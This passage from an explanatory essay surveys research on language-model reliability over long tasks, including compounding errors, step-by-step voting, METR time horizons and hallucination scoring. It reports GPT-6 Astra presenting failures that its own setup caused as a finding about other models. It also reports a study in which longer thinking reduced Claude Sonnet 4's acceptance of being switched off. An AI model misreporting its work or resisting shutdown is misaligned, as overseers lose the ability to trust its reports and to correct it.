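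To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. When the history had no errors, any decline by turn 100 had to come from length. Small models did decline, but models with more than 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy at turn 100, even in the very large models, and adding more lowered it further. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A likely reason for it is that pre-training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, and the most plausible continuation of a record full of errors is another error.

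So errors aren't independent, and the formula overestimates success for these models. It is harder to say how often this happens outside the laboratory. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar happened in 20% to 48% of them, but they relied on short descriptions of what went wrong.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that one model can have different error rates on different parts of the same task. Qwen3-8B, without thinking, processed 400 records in a row. For each record, it had to write how many it had seen, add two numbers, copy some text, and flag any code that had appeared before. In 20 runs it never miscounted, but its error rate at spotting duplicates rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because the most widely separated duplicates could only come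 late. But when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model miscounted in every run.

Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a short line with the true count came before each later record, the model returned to the right number within two steps, again in all 20 runs. This differs from self-conditioning, in which earlier errors lead the model to make new ones, because here the model kept adding one correctly to a number it hadn't checked.

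Real agents show both kinds of dependence, along with some recovery. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by recent agents in software engineering, computer use and science, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. After a wrong step, the next one was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. Some of this may reflect hard tasks, where an agent takes more wrong steps throughout. The agents still solved the task 30.5% of the time after a first mistake, so the assumption that one error is fatal is also wrong. Software agents often recovered without noticing what they had done wrong, because feedback from the environment steered them back. Agents operating a computer noticed more of their errors but got stuck because they had less feedback.

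### What thinking changes

Sinha and colleagues repeated the injected-error test on Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, and self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest this is because reinforcement learning rewards right answers rather than plausible continuations, and because the software removes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Prompting ordinary models to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

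Asking models to check their earlier totals didn't work well either. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks filled the context window and performance collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself. Deleting old turns from the context helped ordinary models much more. That is easy to do in this task because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns.

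Thinking also lets a model carry out far more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words all at once and searched for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 managed fewer than six without a chain of thought, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to 99.99% accuracy per step and Claude's to 99.95%, a difference of only 0.04 percentage points.

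DeepSeek-V3's failure at six numbers isn't a structural limit. The numbers in a running sum can be added in any order, so it can be computed in parallel, and the problem is in TC0. Some setting of a transformer's weights could therefore do it in one pass, but training hadn't found one. Sinha and colleagues also had models multiply a series of 2 × 2 tables of numbers (matrices), which they expected to be harder to do in parallel. Models that answered directly couldn't multiply even two, and thinking helped a great deal here too. But multiplying two such matrices takes a small, fixed amount of arithmetic, so we can't infer much about depth from this failure either. Sinha and colleagues describe their results as observations about current models, not as inherent properties of transformers.

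Qwen3-Next, which combines ordinary attention with layers that carry a running state, outlasted larger models that use only attention. This hints that architecture matters, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

### Voting on every step

In the Tower of Hanoi experiments described earlier, models from early 2025 failed with about eight or more disks, even when they made only a few moves at a time. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, without modifying it.

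Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model writes the next move and the resulting position, which both go into the next prompt. This limited history may be why the model avoided the loops that occurred in Su and colleagues' experiment, where the models had access to all their earlier moves.

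MAKER also asks for each move several times and keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. To see how reliable this is, suppose that each vote is right with probability p, and that the wrong votes all agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. It contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and the other way round. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and it is less likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k. That factor is the same for every sequence, so it is also the odds that the right answer wins. The chance of getting one step right is therefore

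1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

and the chance of getting all s steps right is that number to the power s.

With p = 0.99 and a required lead of k = 3 votes, a wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 steps, which gives a 34% chance of completing 1,048,575 steps without an error. With k = 4, the chance is 99%. Without voting, it is practically zero. Each extra vote of lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely, so a task 99 times as long needs only one more vote of lead. In general, k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong only about once in 1,000 short responses. At that error rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run with k = 3, the value Meyerson and colleagues used.

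Each vote has to cover a small piece of the task. If each call covered 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one response in 23,000 would be entirely right, and collecting a few correct responses that agreed would take an enormous number of calls. The expected amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of steps per call. When each call covers one step, it grows only slightly faster than linearly with the length of the task, though a million moves still took more than three million responses.

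Reasoning models had no clear advantage at single moves, and some would have cost thousands of dollars more. Once a response passed about 700 tokens, its error rate jumped to around 10%, because the model's reasoning had usually become confused. MAKER therefore discarded any response that was too long or in the wrong format. Discarding them mattered mainly for steps where several votes went wrong together. This happened more often than the formula predicts, and one step took 18 rounds of voting.

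Sinha and colleagues had also tried voting at each turn of their running-sum task, using as many tokens as a chain of thought would have taken, but it barely helped. One likely reason is that their model had to answer immediately with its whole history in view, so separate attempts often made the same mistake, which voting can't remove. MAKER's model, by contrast, could write out some reasoning and saw only the current position, so its errors were more likely to vary between attempts.

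### Steps on which the majority is wrong

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) examines shared errors and applies the same method to Checker Jumping, another of the Apple puzzles. Pushkin and Abbé gave the models the strategy and had them make one move per call. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step. In Checker Jumping, it was almost always right on most steps, but wrong more than half the time on a few.

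More voting makes such a step worse. If p is 40%, the voting formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning the vote with k = 3 and only a 2% chance with k = 10. Each call receives only the current board, so a wrong board goes to the next call as if it were correct, and nothing later can reveal the mistake.

The models usually picked the right move and then copied the board incorrectly. In a long row of identical checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, as the Tower of Hanoi's disks already are, but they didn't test it.

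Their remedy, LEAD, first asks the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if it is the same every time. If not, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting both from the current board and from the one before it. LEAD discards any continuation that contradicts the moves already made, then chooses the disputed move by a vote among the rest. This works because a move that is hard for the model to start from can be easier when the model starts earlier and works through it. With 15 checkers of each color, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

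The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | Checkers of each color | One call per move | Voting on each move | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

With voting, GPT-5.2's results go from 100% to zero and back to 96% as the puzzle grows. They seem to depend on whether the solution passes through a board that the model usually copies wrong. The number of steps can't explain the drop and recovery. Different models had trouble with different boards, so voting across a mixture of models might prevent some of these errors.

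With 13 checkers of each color, o4-mini used about seven million tokens to make 195 moves with LEAD, nearly five times as many as with plain voting. Both OpenAI models ran at low reasoning effort, so the experiment doesn't show whether longer thinking on each move would have fixed the copying errors with fewer tokens.

### Tasks that don't split into steps

All these methods need someone to define the steps in advance. MAKER also relied on a strategy given in the prompt. Meyerson and colleagues have built an early version in which the model itself divides up the problem, with promising results on multiplying long numbers. They say the central open question is whether there are important problems that nobody can divide this way.

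Breaking a task into small steps and voting on each one is harder in real work than in a puzzle. The current state of a puzzle fits in a few lines, but a programmer changing one part of a large system may need to know about many others, and a summary that omits a necessary detail can cause an error that is undetectable in later steps. Voting also relies on matching answers, as with correct Hanoi moves. Correct paragraphs or programs are almost never identical, so something has to judge whether they are equivalent, and that judge can make mistakes. In research or design, the best next step may be one that most attempts miss.

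For such tasks, a model can still run the whole task several times, and the best attempt can be chosen. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, with 4 billion weights, to find the first mistake in an agent's run, and used it to choose among complete runs. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repairs and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biological data analysis. Unlike step-by-step voting, choosing among complete runs can't combine a good first half of one run with a good second half of another, so at least one run has to succeed from start to finish.

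## What do results on real long tasks show?

Most real work isn't a series of identical steps, so a model's error rate on puzzles is a poor guide to how much real work it can finish. METR, the nonprofit AI evaluator whose data Ord and Zhao analyzed, instead measures tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. The best models' time horizon grew from a few minutes in 2023 to about 12 hours in early 2026. But the tasks tested are mostly programming tasks that software can grade, and models do much worse on messier work.

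### How METR measures a task

METR pays people to do most of the tasks. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. METR then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

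P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the ratio of t to h, so in this model going from one hour to two adds as much difficulty as going from 10 hours to 20. Setting P to 80% gives an 80% horizon of h/4^(1/β).

In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists these figures alongside those of earlier models. GPT-5's two horizons imply a β of about 0.8, which would give it roughly a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

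METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A set of 1,000 one-hour math problems also doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them at once. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

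The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Making several attempts and picking the best would therefore have helped mainly with the mixed third. In its 2025 blog post on the method, METR suggested that agents struggle to string actions together more than they lack the skills for single steps. GPT-5's results suggest that this explains only some of the failures, because if random slips caused most of them, GPT-5 would have failed every time on far fewer tasks.

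### From minutes to hours

The table gives some of METR's estimates. All but the last come from a January 2026 revision, before METR corrected a modelling error that March. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figure for Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
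| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

The horizon has doubled about every seven months on average since 2019, but the pace has picked up. In its January revision, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. With the older set of tasks, the estimates were 165 and 109 days, so the trend depends partly on which tasks METR includes. The revision also raised METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

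The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only five of the revised suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other times were estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and that accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every model's measured horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

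Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that they are. Among tasks that take people two to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AI systems, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may therefore come from the choice of scale. That choice can't explain the growth since then, which took place above 30 minutes.

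It also surprised people who follow the subject closely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, and METR was running out of hard tasks. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its task suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

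### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite extends to tasks of about a work week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after the January revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computation, much as Ord had argued. No slowdown had appeared on METR's software tasks by November, though it may still come.

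The report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that METR also wanted to test work whose answers no program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Still, the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", so models seem to be improving at this task too, from a low level. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

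A fairly simple explanation for the difference is training. Reinforcement learning depends on grading each attempt, and a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong. If this is the cause, the weakness lies in what current training can teach, and better grading could reduce it without changing the architecture. The results also fit a limit in the architecture, since METR's tests didn't vary it. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

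### Work without an answer key

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Its researchers graded the output by the standards they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the employee standard.

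A score of 65% still meant a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. A model can have a high average score and still fail most tasks, because missed requirements compound in the same way as errors at single steps. A model that meets each of ten requirements 90% of the time would meet all ten in only 35% of its work.

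Some of the errors came from poor judgment rather than poor execution. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the tested models, although its own setup had caused them. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style and asked to design a graphic, but it included so much information that the result was hard to read. In general, models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks where they had to pick up a pattern from examples or decide what mattered.

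Epoch had also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. No model met the standard on the remaining tasks, but a test that drops tasks once models can do them will keep showing failures even as models take over more of the work.

AI companies have begun to publish similar figures about their own research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, examined where the agents' performance remained uneven. Agents finished 46% of the tasks researchers delegated to them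 that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The two findings are compatible, because an agent can complete some tasks that would take a person days and still fail at about half of those that would take a few hours. OpenAI also found its models weaker on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America.

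### Is the real horizon tens of times shorter?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used OpenAI's figures, and Google's from the Gemini 4 Argon model card, to argue against forecasts that extend METR's trend to real work. METR hadn't measured all the models he needed, so he estimated their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 1, 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes).

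The 33-fold and 41-fold ratios are fairer because they compare each company's data with its own models, whereas comparing internal data with the best models available anywhere makes the gap larger. Both ratios still depend on a conversion from one benchmark to another, and Naam acknowledges objections to using the index this way. The 26.7-hour estimate is also well beyond the 16 hours that METR's older suite could reliably measure.

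The human hours aren't equivalent either. METR times people who are new to a project, and says a new hire or freelancer could do its two-hour tasks in two hours. A researcher who already knows the code might need far less time. If the companies' figures count the hours of experienced staff, each of those hours represents more work than one of METR's, which explains part of the gap.

Naam's choice of 80% success also matters. If OpenAI's 12-minute figure and its 46% success rate at two to four hours describe the same agents, a logistic curve through both gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. These agents would fail at one in five 12-minute tasks but complete nearly half of the tasks 14 times as long. So many of the failures on short tasks probably have little to do with length. An agent might lack background knowledge or misunderstand what the researcher wanted.

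Naam also considers the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. Suppose an agent has an 80% horizon of one hour on possible tasks, and its success declines with task length at about the rate METR measured for GPT-5. If 15% of its tasks are impossible, it must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its measured 80% horizon drops to about 11 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls by only about a third. If more than 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon at all. Even so, real work includes impossible tasks, and a good colleague would notice the problem and ask about it.

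Naam's critics also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published comparable figures. But Anthropic's Fable 5.2 also failed to meet Epoch's standard, so Anthropic's models evidently do worse on messy work than their benchmark scores suggest, whatever the size of the gap.

These objections make the ratio uncertain, but a gap remains. METR had found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. It expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 33-fold difference is within that range, so Naam's evidence counts mainly against forecasts that apply the software trend to all work.

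How much the gap matters depends on whether it is growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real research grew at METR's current rate, they would stay about 18 months behind. Naam argues from OpenAI's figures for June to October that they are growing much more slowly. At METR's rate, though, the horizon would have doubled only about once in that time, and researchers who come to trust their agents more will probably give them harder work, which could hide such an increase. The slower growth is plausible, but four months of data can't establish it.

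### What produced the gains?

Even on software tasks, the trend doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from longer thinking. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared progress before and after reasoning models arrived. On three of four measures, including METR's horizon, reasoning models brought a one-time jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. But within the same few months, developers began using written chains of thought, more reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer, so the timing doesn't show how much each change contributed.

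The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code, and no external tools. If longer thinking alone had caused the speed-up, we would expect to see it on WeirdML too. Epoch suggests that WeirdML didn't accelerate because recent training hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. The lack of acceleration is weak evidence, however, because WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

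METR provides better evidence about the surrounding software. When it moved to a new evaluation system, it ran five models on the same tasks in both the old and new systems.

| Model | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

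Changing the system altered a model's horizon by about a third at most, and some of that was due to chance. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 31-fold in the old system and 45-fold in the new one. Most of the growth must therefore have come from the models and how they used their tokens and tools. This counts against Marcus's view that agents improved because of the rule-based code around them, although it doesn't refute it. METR adjusts the scaffold to suit each model, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Both systems also gave the models tools, so the results don't show how well the models would have done without them.

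Isolating the effect of thinking time would require running one model in one scaffold on long tasks and changing only its token budget. METR's published horizons don't show this effect because METR checks that each model has enough tokens, which is sensible for measuring ability. The experiments by Yang and colleagues come closer to isolating it. Extra plans and reviews didn't help their models use apps or the command line, but those models could already think at length.

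Faster research became another important cause in 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It also concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If METR is right, some of the recent growth reflects how quickly developers find improvements. The assessment doesn't show whether those improvements lie in the training, the use of thinking time or the architecture, which companies rarely describe for their newest models.

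### Predictions of a ceiling

The trend contradicts LeCun's claim that compounding errors are "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The horizon grew about 200-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. Under his formula, errors would have to become about 200 times rarer to produce that growth. If models instead learned to correct their errors, the formula doesn't apply. An undisclosed redesign could in principle explain the improvement in proprietary models, but DeepSeek publicly showed with R1 that reinforcement learning could greatly extend what a transformer does. The trend and the AI proofs of 2026 also make it hard to maintain that language models can handle only short or familiar problems.

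METR's results have no bearing on the theorems about a single pass, since the agents write as many intermediate steps as they need. The results also don't show whether models can become reliable enough to work unsupervised. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. LeCun's broader claim, that scaling up language models won't lead to human-level AI, also remains open, because software tasks with clear instructions are a small part of what people do.

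METR's time horizon is least informative about whether an agent retains what it learns from one task to the next. METR chooses self-contained tasks so that neither the person nor the agent needs to know the project beforehand. People in most jobs start without that knowledge and get better over months, as Patel's video editors did. An agent could reach a one-month horizon on METR's tasks and still start each new assignment knowing no more than when it started the last one.

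## Which failures does more thinking leave in place or make worse?

Apple's puzzles and METR's tasks are hard partly because they take many steps. Language models also make mistakes on questions that take very few steps, such as counting two pieces of fruit or giving a little-known person's birthday. It isn't obvious how more thinking would help with these questions, and it sometimes makes the answers worse.

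*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song et al., 2026) distinguishes three types of failure. Fundamental failures come from the architecture and affect many kinds of task, application-specific limitations appear in particular fields, and robustness issues are inconsistent answers to slightly different versions of a question. Calling a failure fundamental requires evidence about its cause, though. If different training or a different prompt removes a failure from a transformer, the architecture didn't make it inevitable.

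### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which reasoning models do worse the longer they think. In the simplest task, the prompt tells the model that it has an apple and an orange, includes as many as five irrelevant probability statements or Python snippets, and asks how many fruits it has, which is always two.

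Researchers tested nine models from the first half of 2025 in two ways. In the controlled test, they told each model how much to think. In the natural test, they set no amount, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones.

On simple counting questions with irrelevant details added, Claude Opus 4 was almost perfectly accurate with little or no thinking. With a larger thinking budget, its accuracy fell to 85–90% when the distractions were about probability and to about 80% when they were code. With five probability statements added, DeepSeek's R1 got 70% right in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and its accuracy with the code distractions improved as its budget grew. In the reasoning that the researchers could read, models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant details and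 tried to use everything in the prompt.

Familiar wording could mislead the models too. One question mentions a room of people in which two probably share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognized the birthday paradox, a standard probability puzzle, and started working through its complicated solution. Adding irrelevant statements tended to raise accuracy here, most of all for o3, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognize. If the models were generally bad at ignoring irrelevant text, accuracy would have fallen, so the errors more likely came from an association learned in training.

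Another task was predicting students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation with actual grades. As Opus 4 thought longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Including 8 or 16 other students' grades in the prompt largely fixed this.

On logic puzzles that ask who lives where or does what, given a list of clues, almost every model did worse in its longer answers when it chose how long to think. In their shortest answers, the models worked through the clues systematically, while in their longest they often tried every arrangement and second-guessed sound deductions. But when the researchers set the thinking budget, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, improved overall with more thinking.

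Whether the model or the researchers set the length matters because trouble with a question may cause a long answer rather than result from it. A comment on the LessWrong post *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* points out that comparing answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but not for whether the model got stuck on that attempt. Getting stuck could explain the results on the logic puzzles and R1's fall to 30%, which appeared only when R1 chose its own length. It can't explain Opus 4's decline at counting, which also appeared when the researchers set the budget.

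Gema and colleagues also tested whether more thinking leads models to express more worrying preferences. As thinking increased, the share of answers accepting being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 but rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend.

Nobody appears to have repeated these tasks on the models of late 2026. In related work, *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) counted how often additional reasoning flips an answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and found that longer reasoning is associated with abandoning correct answers. Extra thinking kept helping a model distilled from R1 for longer than it helped s1, although both have 32 billion weights. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes wasteful reasoning from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one, and finds that making models more concise doesn't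 by itself prevent the harmful kind. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), studies often find that accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning chain and then declines. The survey also notes that wrong answers often come from longer chains than right ones, but this could be because models keep going when they are stuck.

These declines don't look structural. They vary greatly between models, a few examples can remove them, and Gema and colleagues found none on standard arithmetic tests. Training that teaches a model when to stop would be a natural remedy.

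### Is making things up unavoidable?

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) claims that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a mathematical argument for a similar claim about arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate on a particular day. No rule determines these facts, so a model that never saw one can't work it out.

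A model is calibrated, roughly speaking, if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often statements of that kind occur in real text. Every training set lacks some true facts, so a calibrated model must give some probability to statements it has never seen. Nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods, because the model can't distinguish the few true unseen statements from the many false ones. The Good-Turing method estimates how much probability this is from the share of facts that occur exactly once in the data. If that share is 20%, a calibrated model should invent roughly a fifth of the facts of this kind that it writes, even if the training data contain no errors.

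A model can avoid hallucinating, despite the theorem, by declining to answer. One that replied "I don't know" to every question would never hallucinate, though it would be useless. The theorem applies to a model that writes text as probable as the text it learned from, but after pre-training, developers change that behavior through further training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* notes that this further training lowers the hallucination rate and makes models less calibrated. An assistant can therefore avoid making things up, but only by leaving some questions unanswered.

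Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why models guess when they are unsure. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses c points. A guess that is right with probability p then gains p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, guessing improves the expected score only above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of three points, only above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the main existing benchmarks to change their scoring, because they think adding more hallucination tests won't help while the popular leaderboards still reward guessing.

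Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, made the same complaint when it introduced a benchmark of factual questions that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't fully correct. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model answered wrongly in half the cases where it didn't give a fully correct answer, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

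In October 2026, the rate was 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). For three of these models, the published figures allow a rough estimate of the results per 100 questions. The last column applies a harsher penalty of three points per wrong answer.

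| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score with a one-point penalty | Score with a three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 42 |

When there is no penalty for wrong answers, Opus 5.5 scores highest of the three models. With a one-point penalty, Carbon scores highest, and with a three-point penalty, Opus scores far below both Gemini models. A company that trains its model to do well on tests with no penalty will probably get a model that guesses.

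Hallucination rates can change quickly between versions of a model. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which also answered 4 percentage points more of the questions correctly. By November, the rate was back up to 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), even though that model was more capable overall.

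### Does thinking help with facts?

All those figures compare different models. To isolate the effect of thinking, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested each of 14 models at several effort levels or thinking budgets, without web access (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*). They counted wrong answers as a share of all questions. For most models, more thinking did not consistently raise accuracy.

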